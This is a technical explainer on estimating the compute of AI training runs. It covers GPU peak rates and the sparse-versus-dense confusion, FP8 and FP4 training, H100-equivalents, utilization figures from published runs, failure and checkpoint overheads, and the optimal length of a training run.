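In Lockwood's table, 1,979 teraFLOP/s is the H100's sparse rate for both FP16 and BF16 and its dense rate for FP8. NVIDIA's product page also lists 1,979 for FP16, with an asterisk. The H100 NVIDIA datasheet explains that the rates with an asterisk assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Someone who mistakes 1,979 for the dense 16-bit rate may not notice the error if they remember the number from an FP8 calculation. Similarly, 989 is both the dense rate for FP16 and the sparse rate for TF32, a format with FP32's range but fewer digits.

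NVIDIA's labels have also varied. Its page for the B200 and B300 boards gives 72 petaFLOP/s (7.2e16 FLOP/s) of FP8 for eight chips and notes that the dense rate is half that, which works out to 4.5 petaFLOP/s per chip. Its page for the DGX GB300, a rack of 72 B300s, lists 720 petaFLOP/s of FP8 "without sparsity". That label is almost certainly wrong, because it would make each chip more than twice as fast in the rack as on the board. NVIDIA's specifications for the similar GB200 rack imply 5 petaFLOP/s of dense FP8 per B200, about 11% more than on the eight-chip board. The common statement that a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s is based on this faster version. The version on the board equals about 2.3.

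Sparsity and a lower-precision number format can both inflate the total quoted for a whole system. Nvidia's white paper describes a cluster of 256 H100s as delivering one exaFLOP (1e18 operations) per second, which is the sparse FP8 rate. The cluster's peak rate in dense BF16 is about a quarter of that.

### Sparsity

Nvidia's sparse rates rely on 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighboring weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs) must be zero. The chip stores the other two weights along with their positions and skips the multiplications by zero, so it can finish a matrix multiplication in half the time. The specification sheet counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the stated rate, but the chip still performs the same number of operations per second.

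Ordinary training cannot use this feature because the weights start as random numbers and almost none of them are exactly zero, so they don't have the required pattern. The standard procedure is to train the model normally, set the two smallest weights in each group to zero, and then train it further to recover the lost accuracy. The feature helps when people run the finished model, after most of the training compute has been used.

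Even a developer who imposed the 2:4 pattern from the start would not get twice the speed. Training a layer involves three matrix multiplications that normally take equal time, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The first uses the weights in their original layout. The second uses them with rows and columns swapped, which generally breaks the pattern, and the third doesn't use the weights. If only the forward pass runs at double speed, the total time falls from 3 units to 2.5, a speedup of 1.2. A special pattern that still holds after the swap would raise the speedup to 1.5.

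P should therefore always be the dense rate. NVIDIA's sheet for Rubin lists two FP4 rates, a sparse one of 50 petaFLOP/s for "inference" (running a finished model) and a dense one of 35 petaFLOP/s for "training".

### The formats large runs use

DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early public example of FP8 training at large scale. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3e24 FLOP. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market.

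DeepSeek took several precautions when using FP8. It gave each small block of numbers its own scale factor so that one unusually large value wouldn't force all the others toward zero. It also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products, so it moved the running totals to FP32 after every 128 products. It kept several sensitive parts of the model, including the attention calculation (which relates tokens to one another), in BF16 or FP32.

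To measure how FP8 affects model quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. With FP8, the loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. DeepSeek did not repeat the full run in BF16, so the comparison covers less than a tenth of the full run's tokens.

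Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in BF16 in 2024. In April 2025 it said it was using FP8 and 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters per token. Most leading companies don't publish their formats, but Epoch AI believes major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training. FP8 is a more reasonable default than BF16 for a run on current chips.

Evidence on 4-bit training is newer and comes from smaller runs. In *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (January 2025), Wang, Gong, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The largest finished with a loss of 1.97, almost 5% above the 1.88 reached in BF16. Later that year, in *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman, Banner and Soudry trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. After a final phase at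 higher precision, its results on standard tests were similar to those of a BF16 model. Both groups simulated FP4 rounding on chips without FP4 matrix units, so they measured the effect on quality but not the time saved.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reported a much longer test in September 2025. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, about 7e23 FLOP, and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. In 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them per token, and was trained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. That training took about 1.8e24 FLOP, less than 1% of the 3e26 estimated for the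 largest runs of 2024.

Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model also shows why a 4-bit run can't use the FP4 rate for everything. About 16% of its linear layers, where most of the matrix multiplication happens, stayed in BF16. If those layers account for 16% of the operations, the average peak rate on a B200 is

1 ÷ (0.84/9 + 0.16/2.25) ≈ 6.1 petaFLOP/s

instead of 9. On Rubin the same mixture averages 15.6 petaFLOP/s instead of 35, which is slower than running everything in FP8. The 16% of operations in BF16 would take over 60% of the time. Running those layers in FP8 would raise the average to about 30, if the model still trained well.

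### Should an FP8 operation count as much as a BF16 one?

A compute budget has good reason to count operations in the two formats equally. A model with a given number of parameters needs the same number of operations per token in either format. If the FP8 version learns almost as well, a budget that ignored the halved training time would underestimate the model a developer could train. The legal thresholds also treat the formats equally. The EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't specify a number of bits, and Executive Order 14110 counted "integer or floating-point operations" alike.

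The argument against counting FP8 and BF16 operations equally is that an 8-bit multiplication is less work than a 16-bit one. If they count equally, switching a fleet from BF16 to FP8 doubles its operation count without adding a chip, and a chart of available compute would show growth that came only from the change of format. One alternative is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an FP8 operation counts as half a BF16 operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, if the rate is in teraFLOP/s. US export rules use TPP to determine which chips need a license, and Epoch AI used it to measure performance per dollar.

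Training results suggest that half is much too low. Nvidia's paper provides a rough way to convert a loss gap into extra training. Nvidia compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format, on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% above the BF16 version's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If closing a one-percentage-point gap always took 36% more tokens, closing DeepSeek's 0.25% gap would take about 8% more training. An FP8 operation would then be worth over 90% of a BF16 operation.

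By the same conversion, a 1.5% gap would take almost 60% more training to close, so an FP4 operation would be worth a little over 60% of an FP8 operation. Doubling the rate would then give only about a quarter more useful training. This estimate extrapolates from one small model, and better 4-bit methods could shrink the gap. Still, it supports counting FP8 and BF16 operations equally in C and treating an FP4 budget with more caution. TPP is better suited to comparing hardware than to comparing training runs.

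U must be measured against the peak rate for the same number format as P. A BF16 run at 40% of the H100's BF16 peak is at 20% of its FP8 peak, so multiplying the FP8 peak by 40% would give twice the correct result.

### H100-equivalents

The H100e totals for each year's output compare chips by their dense 8-bit peak:

H100e = number of chips × (dense 8-bit peak per chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)

Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI accepts either FP8 or INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) as the 8-bit format. It argues that the choice usually doesn't matter, because peak rates tend to double when the number of bits halves, which keeps the ratio between two chips the same in any format.

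Google's older TPU v4 is an exception because it is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's sales table converts 66,457 of these chips to 9,234 H100e, or 0.14 each, which implies an 8-bit peak of 275 teraFLOP/s. The chip's BF16 peak is also 275 teraFLOP/s, or 0.28 of an H100's. The A100 is only 13% faster than the TPU v4 in BF16, but it counts as 0.32 H100e because its INT8 rate is double its BF16 rate.

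The right figure for the TPU v4 depends on the number format the H100s would use for training. If they use BF16, a TPU v4 should count as 0.28 of an H100. If they use FP8, it should count as 0.14, because the TPU v4 gains no speed from the lower precision. The A100's figure would then be wrong, because the A100 has no FP8 mode and developers don't normally train large models in INT8. It would train in BF16, at about 0.16 of an H100's FP8 rate.

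The TPU v4 error barely affects recent totals. Counting each chip as 0.28 H100e would raise Google's 2023 output from 0.19 to 0.22 million H100e, while its 2025 output was over 2 million. Rubin will have a much larger effect. Its FP8 rate is 4.4 times its BF16 rate, probably because Nvidia used most of the additional transistors for low-precision arithmetic. The table shows how many H100s each chip equals by three measures, with TPP calculated in whichever format gives the highest score.

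| Chip | By BF16 | By 8-bit (H100e) | By TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

TPP gives a sensible answer for the TPU v4 but doesn't fix the problem with Rubin. It also rates the B300 50% above the B200, although the B300 is faster only in FP4.

A million Rubins will count as 8.8 million H100e in the sales totals, but in a BF16 training run they could supply only as much compute as 4 million H100s. Nvidia's comparisons assume the faster formats. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large model with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 system needs. Most of that reduction would come from Rubin's higher peak speed, which is 3.5 times a GB200 chip's in both FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times in BF16.

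INT8 rates can also understate the newest chips. Nvidia cut the B300's INT8 rate to one twenty-fourth of its FP8 rate, so anyone who reads "8-bit" as INT8 would count a B300 as less than a tenth of an H100. H100e measures only peak arithmetic. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

### One fleet at three rates

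Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 include 2,671,890 H100s and H200s. Multiplying that number by each of the H100's rates gives the fleet's peak throughput and the most it could do in 100 days without a pause:

| Rate | Per chip | Whole fleet | 100 days at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 989 teraFLOP/s | 2.6e21 FLOP/s | 2.3e28 FLOP |
| Dense FP8 | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 5.3e21 FLOP/s | 4.6e28 FLOP |
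| Sparse FP8, by mistake | 3,958 teraFLOP/s | 1.1e22 FLOP/s | 9.1e28 FLOP |

The third row is twice what the fleet could do in FP8 and four times what it could do in BF16. Using the sparse BF16 rate for a BF16 run would give 5.3e21 FLOP/s, which is also the correct figure for FP8, so a reader could find the error only if the estimate included the number format.

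## How much of the peak a training run achieves

Peak throughput assumes that a chip's matrix units are never idle. In practice they are idle half the time or more, and published results for large models range from about an eighth of the peak to a little over half. The utilization U accounts for both the chips' speed while training and the share of the run they spend training.

### Model FLOP utilization

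Engineers measure the speed with model FLOP utilization, or MFU. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 A100s, and each chip processed about 380 tokens per second. That is 6 × 65e9 × 380 = 1.48e14 FLOP/s per chip, or 47.5% of the A100's 16-bit peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5% for the same run. The formula omits the operations attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which involve no parameters, and counting them explains most gaps of this size.

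The omission causes a large error when texts are long. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that a chip training Qwen3-235B on sequences of 131,072 tokens processed 1,556 tokens per second and did 1,150 teraFLOP/s. The model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives only 205 teraFLOP/s.

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. For an MoE model, the formula should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so using the total would make its MFU 18 times too high.

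### Recomputed operations and lost time

Hardware FLOP utilization gives higher figures than MFU because it also counts operations that are repeated to save memory. A chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. When they don't fit in memory, the software discards some and calculates them again. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

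Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports a hardware utilization of 57.8%, which counts operations that were repeated during training. In its later TPU v4 benchmarks, Google gives PaLM's model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which leaves out those repeats, as 46%. A compute budget should use MFU, because the repeated operations don't train the model any further.

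Neither measure normally covers the time when training has stopped. The utilization for a whole run is therefore

U = MFU × fraction of time spent training

The second factor excludes time spent on restarts and on work that a failure wiped out. The AI company Reflection published both factors in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it in BF16 for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, which are B300 chips in racks of 72. The average MFU was 18% and the fraction of time was 77%, so U was about 14%.

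The token count provides a check. Beam's initial training covered 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP. At peak, the chips could have done 2.6e25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so U was 13%.

### Where the rest goes

Many steps in training run below the chip's peak because memory can't supply numbers fast enough. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists a GB200 chip, the rack version of the B200, at 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Peak speed usually halves each time the bits per number double, which gives a BF16 peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s. At two bytes per number, the chip can fetch 4e12 numbers per second, so it must perform about 600 operations on each one to reach that peak. A large matrix multiplication reuses numbers often enough to do that. Steps such as normalization, which rescales a layer's values, do only a few operations per number and leave the matrix units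 nearly idle.

NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the time when training Llama 3 405B, which uses every parameter on every token, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. Small experts have small matrices, so each number is reused in fewer calculations. Sorting the tokens and sending them to the right experts adds about 9% to the time per layer, even after optimization.

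Communication between chips also takes time. No single chip can hold a large model, so the chips must exchange partial results at every layer. In an MoE model, each token must also be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. For DeepSeek-V3, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time when the experts are spread over several servers, if engineers don't optimize it. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips with fast links, which removes most of that delay. According to NVIDIA, the main limit is then the CPU, which can't launch tasks on the chips quickly enough.

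Developers also divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work in sequence, like stations on an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a training step, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on that model family, gives the ratio of idle to working time as

(groups − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where M is the number of portions into which the developer cuts each group's share of the data, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds. With 16 groups, 32 portions and one block per group, the ratio is 47%. Four blocks per group would lower it to 12%, at the cost of more communication.

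A few slow machines can slow a whole run, because every chip waits for the slowest one at each step. In *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance traced unexplained differences in speed between identical runs to about 0.5% of its machines. Monitoring a run also takes time. At one point, whenever Reflection collected statistics about its run, its chips spent about 15 seconds of that step doing so.

### Measured runs

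An older guide from Epoch AI lists a utilization of 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Later runs did much better. ByteDance reported 55% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation. Meta trained Llama 3 405B at 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the data per step the same when it doubled the number of chips, so each chip had less to work on between exchanges.

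Benchmarks on smaller clusters show higher utilization. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, tested the same Llama model for the research firm SemiAnalysis, using runs on NVIDIA's own cluster. BF16 utilization stayed around 54% in runs on 576 to 2,304 H100s, while Meta's figure at 16,384 chips was a quarter lower.

The table gives the speed per chip and what share that is of the chip's peak in the number format used. The shares for the GB200 and GB300 benchmarks are based on assumed peaks of 2,500 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 5,000 in FP8. Reflection calculated its share from a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, and with a peak of 2,500 it would be 19%.

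| Model | Chips | Format | TeraFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's run | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | BF16 | 534 | 54% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 2,304 H100 | FP8 | 851 | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B (MoE), benchmark | 256 H100 | BF16 | 320 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE), benchmark | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 368 | 19% |
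| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE), benchmark | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 857 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE), benchmark | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 1,048 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE), benchmark | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 1,233 | 25% |
| Beam (MoE), steady speed | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 472 | 21% |

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models achieve a clearly smaller share of peak than models that use all their parameters for each token. NVIDIA's MoE benchmarks also overstate what real training achieves, because NVIDIA reported the best settings it found and forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts. In real training, some experts get more tokens than others. ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports 28 to 32% of peak for a 352-billion-parameter MoE model, with 28% on the largest number of chips.

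Utilization is usually low at first on new chips. Patel and Nishball tracked one benchmark, a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s, through 2024. Better software alone raised its BF16 utilization from 34% to 54%, more than a year after the H100 went on sale. In August 2025 they wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was immature and the links inside the racks kept failing. Low early utilization matters for an estimate based on one year's output because all of those chips are new.

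### What FP8 does to the percentage

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU for the FP8 training of Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. If the GPUs were H100s, that is 20% of the FP8 peak but 39% of the BF16 peak. Some sources would report the higher figure. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines MFU relative to the BF16 peak, so a percentage calculated that way must be multiplied by the BF16 peak to recover the achieved FLOP/s, even if the run used FP8.

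Meta had achieved 400 teraFLOP/s per chip when training Llama 3 405B in BF16. Behemoth's chips ran slightly slower, even though they used a format with twice the peak speed. Behemoth's mixture-of-experts (MoE) design probably explains most of this shortfall.

Even for the same model, switching to FP8 falls well short of doubling the speed. In the table, it speeds up Llama 3 405B by a factor of 1.6 and DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s by a factor of 1.2. In PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,856 B200s sped up by a factor of 1.22 to 1.28.

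NVIDIA's time measurements suggest why FP8 doubles the peak but not the training speed. If matrix multiplications take 70% of the time and FP8 halves that part, the total falls from 1 to 0.65, a speedup of 1.54. If they take 50%, the speedup is 1.33. Converting numbers to FP8 also takes some time, although using fewer bits per number reduces communication. Since measured speedups are 1.2 to 1.6 and the peak doubles, utilization in FP8 should be 0.6 to 0.8 times its value in BF16.

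The gap should be wider on Rubin, whose FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. If multiplications took half the training time in BF16, FP8 would make training about 1.6 times as fast, and utilization would fall to less than 0.4 times the BF16 value.

### Failures

Meta's Llama 3 report has the most detailed public record of what stops a large run. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s there were 466 interruptions. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The causes of the other 419 were:

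| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Everything else | 30 |

By these counts, GPUs caused 64% of the unexpected interruptions. (Meta reports 58.7%, because its percentage for faulty GPUs doesn't match its count.) Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

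One broken chip can stop thousands of healthy ones because they all need each other's results at every step. If each chip fails independently at the same average rate, a job with twice as many chips will fail twice as often. The 419 interruptions in 1,296 hours came one every 3.1 hours. That is one per 50,700 chip-hours, so a single H100 would have stopped the job about once in six years. With 1 million chips at the same rate, the expected time between failures is

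50,700 hours ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.051 hours, or about three minutes

The failure rate per chip varies a great deal between clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks of training for Meta's earlier OPT-175B model. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs.

| Job | Chips | Time between failures | Chip-hours per failure | Time between failures with 1 million chips |
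|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | 3 minutes |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 28,900 | 1.7 minutes |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 8.4 hours | 8,300 | 30 seconds |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 29 seconds |

Treating interruptions as strictly proportional to the number of chips is a simplification. A software bug may occur as often on a small cluster as on a large one, and a power failure can disable thousands of chips but counts as one interruption.

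### Checkpoints and spare machines

Developers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to restart training. After a failure, all the chips resume from the last checkpoint. ByteDance's chips pause for only a few seconds while they copy their state to the server's ordinary memory. A background process then writes it to permanent storage as training continues.

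Saving more often wastes time on pauses, and saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. If a pause takes d seconds, the interval between checkpoints is t, a restart takes r, and failures come every m seconds on average, the lost fraction is roughly

d/t + (t/2 + r)/m

The best interval between checkpoints is √(2dm), where d is the pause to save a checkpoint and m is the average time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, with a 5-second pause for each checkpoint and a 10-minute restart after each failure, the best interval is between five and six minutes, and the run loses about 8% of its time. Meta reported that it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

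Restarts account for most of that loss, so shortening them matters most. ByteDance cut the part of startup in which the chips set up their connections from 1,047 seconds to under 5 on 2,048 GPUs. Spare machines also help because the job doesn't have to wait for a repair. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and gave the other eight less important work until the run needed them. These spares are 11% of the chips, and a budget should leave them out of the share S.

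Reflection's restarts wasted more computing time than the stoppage itself. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. This slow recovery lowered Beam's average MFU to 18%, from a steady value of 21%. The fraction of time spent training rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run, after Reflection relaunched it with better fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency.

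Large jobs can do better than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 GPUs. But at 100,000 chips, Llama 3's failure rate would mean a failure every half hour, and ten-minute restarts would take up about a third of the time. An abstract for a talk on Llama 4 at @Scale, an engineering conference, reports that effective training time fell significantly as Meta moved to 100,000 GPUs.

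With a million chips, about three more would fail during each ten-minute restart, and the job would hardly advance. To keep the lost time at 8%, restarts would have to take about 10 seconds and checkpoint pauses less than a tenth of a second. Alternatively, the system could keep training on the other chips while the few that failed are replaced.

### A range for U

Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of peak as typical for large distributed runs. That range fits the BF16 runs of models like Llama 3 but is too high for recent MoE models and for FP8 runs. The ranges below assume that the job spends about 90% of its time training, except at their low end.

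| Format | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| FP8 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| FP4 | 6% | 14% | 28% |

The low BF16 value is close to Beam's result for the whole run, which is the only complete run here on Blackwell racks. The middle value comes from the MoE benchmarks, and the high one lies between Meta's Llama 3 run (about 37% after stoppages) and the H100 benchmark of the same model (about 49%). For FP8, Behemoth and the DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks all give 17 to 22% after stoppages. The high FP8 value would require a model that uses all its parameters, and the low one is roughly Beam's result converted to FP8. The FP4 values are extrapolated without a measured run, assuming that utilization drops from FP8 to FP4 by the same factor of 0.6 to 0.8 as from BF16 to FP8.

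These figures all describe the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reflection later trained Beam for about four weeks by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. About 80% of the roughly 10,500 chips used for reinforcement learning ran the model to produce attempts, and the rest updated it. MFU is a poor measure of the work of producing attempts, and a run that spends much of its time on that work could fall below the ranges.

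On an H100, the middle values are about 300 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 400 in FP8, so using FP8 adds a third to the compute budget, even though the chip's specified peak doubles. Epoch AI's example of a lab with 500,000 H100s assumes 40% of peak. Using the middle FP8 value instead would halve the compute, to about 3e27 FLOP.

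## How long the run lasts and when the chips arrive

The developer chooses how long to run a year's chips, and training for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the compute the same chips supply. More chips can also do the same work in less time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft data center in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month. If the whole site could work on one run just as efficiently, that run would take about 32 hours. Developers have used much of the extra speed to train larger models, so the largest runs still take months.

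### Why a run shouldn't last for years

Chips and training methods improve while a run proceeds. Beyond some length, a developer who started later with better ones would overtake it. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a date D. On the start date s it buys all its chips, and it keeps them for the whole run. The FLOP/s that a dollar buys grows at a constant rate g, so the total FLOP per dollar by the deadline is

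F(s) = H₀ e^(gs) × (D − s)

where H₀ is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. Starting later makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best run length:

g(D − s) − 1 = 0, so T = D − s = 1/g

A developer gains more from waiting for better chips than it loses in training time if the planned run is longer than 1/g, and less if the run is shorter.

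Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for chip performance per dollar, which gives a g of 0.281 per year and a best length of 3.6 years. Improvements in algorithms shorten the best length. An older study of image-recognition models found that the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. The two improvements multiply each other, so their rates add to 0.822, and the best length falls to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget also grows while it waits, the best length is shorter still.

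| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

(The article's introduction and conclusion still give 2.5 to 3 months for the shortest case, although its authors corrected that calculation in 2023.)

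A later update by Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, which gives a best run length of 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the two rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A developer could miss the best run length by several months and lose little compute. In the basic model, a run half as long as the best length yields 82% of the maximum compute, and a run twice as long yields 74%.

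### Adding chips and keeping old weights

The two shortest results in the table assume that a developer can't add chips once the run has begun. If it can, a growing budget gives it no reason to wait, because it can spend next year's money on next year's chips whether or not the run has started. With chips improving, budgets growing and algorithms fixed, the best run length returns to 3.6 years. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort, so its 8.6-month estimate excludes budget growth.

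In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which chips can join during the run but the training algorithm is fixed at the start. At the 2022 rates, the best run length is then 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years for a fixed budget. The best length is shorter because a growing fleet supplies most of its compute late in the run, so starting later loses little compute and lets the whole run use a better algorithm.

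The model also assumes that a later run starts from scratch. In practice, a developer can load saved weights and continue training with an improved method. If every improvement could be applied this way, waiting for better algorithms would gain nothing, and the limit would again be over three years. But some improvements change the network's structure and usually require starting over. The true limit depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from such changes, which the model doesn't estimate.

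Other assumptions could make the best run length shorter. A developer unsure about future chips or budgets has reason to avoid committing money to a long project. A developer that rents chips could wait until just before its deadline and then rent a very large number for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues expect this to work only for runs that need a small fraction of the available capacity, which would rule it out for a run that uses a large share of a year's chips.

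The model's fit to real runs is weak evidence for it, because runs of two or three months would stay within a one-year limit even if developers had never considered the trade-off. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, found that actual runs stayed within all of the model's limits except the shortest, but that the data did not support the underlying theory.

### How long frontier runs have lasted

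The best-documented large runs lasted between two and four months. Epoch AI lists 72 days for both Meta's Llama 2-70B, which trained on about 1,000 A100s, and Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 50 times as much compute. Meta achieved that increase with more and faster chips. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days.

Across a larger sample, runs have become longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they appeared. Their training time grew by a factor of 1.4 per year (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, run lengths would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. The median date implies that a typical frontier run lasted a little over three months in mid-2024 and would last about seven months in October 2026.

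There is little evidence on whether runs have become that long. Epoch AI gives a training time for only 15% of the models in its database and says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. It lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, and estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, but it doesn't give a duration. The run would have lasted 102 days on 100,000 H100s or 51 days on 200,000. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so Grok 4 can't be used to confirm or refute the trend.

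If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster to compensate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4 to that annual growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold per year without further lengthening.

### What counts as one run

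A modern language model is trained in several stages, starting with pretraining, which teaches it to predict text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and can last as long. Reflection pretrained Beam for 22 days on 6,144 chips and spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with roughly 10,500 chips. The run therefore lasted 22 days if only pretraining is counted, or about 50 days if reinforcement learning is included. Reinforcement learning used about 294,000 chip-days (one chip working for one day), more than twice the 135,000 used in pretraining.

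Epoch AI counts all training stages in a model's training time, except time spent on a base model that its developer had already published. Its compute figures do include the base model. Suppose a developer publishes a model after 100 days of pretraining and later releases an improved version after 40 more days of reinforcement learning. The improved version's training time would be 40 days, but its compute total would cover all 140 days. Dividing the compute by the time would greatly overstate the speed of the chips.

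For a compute budget, it makes sense to count every stage that leads to one release, with separate numbers for each stage:

C = P × (N₁T₁U₁ + N₂T₂U₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of chips the run uses in each stage, so they already account for the share. U₂, the utilization for reinforcement learning, will often be well below U₁. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that AI laboratories are now focusing on increasing the compute for reinforcement learning, so pretraining times alone will increasingly understate the length of a run.

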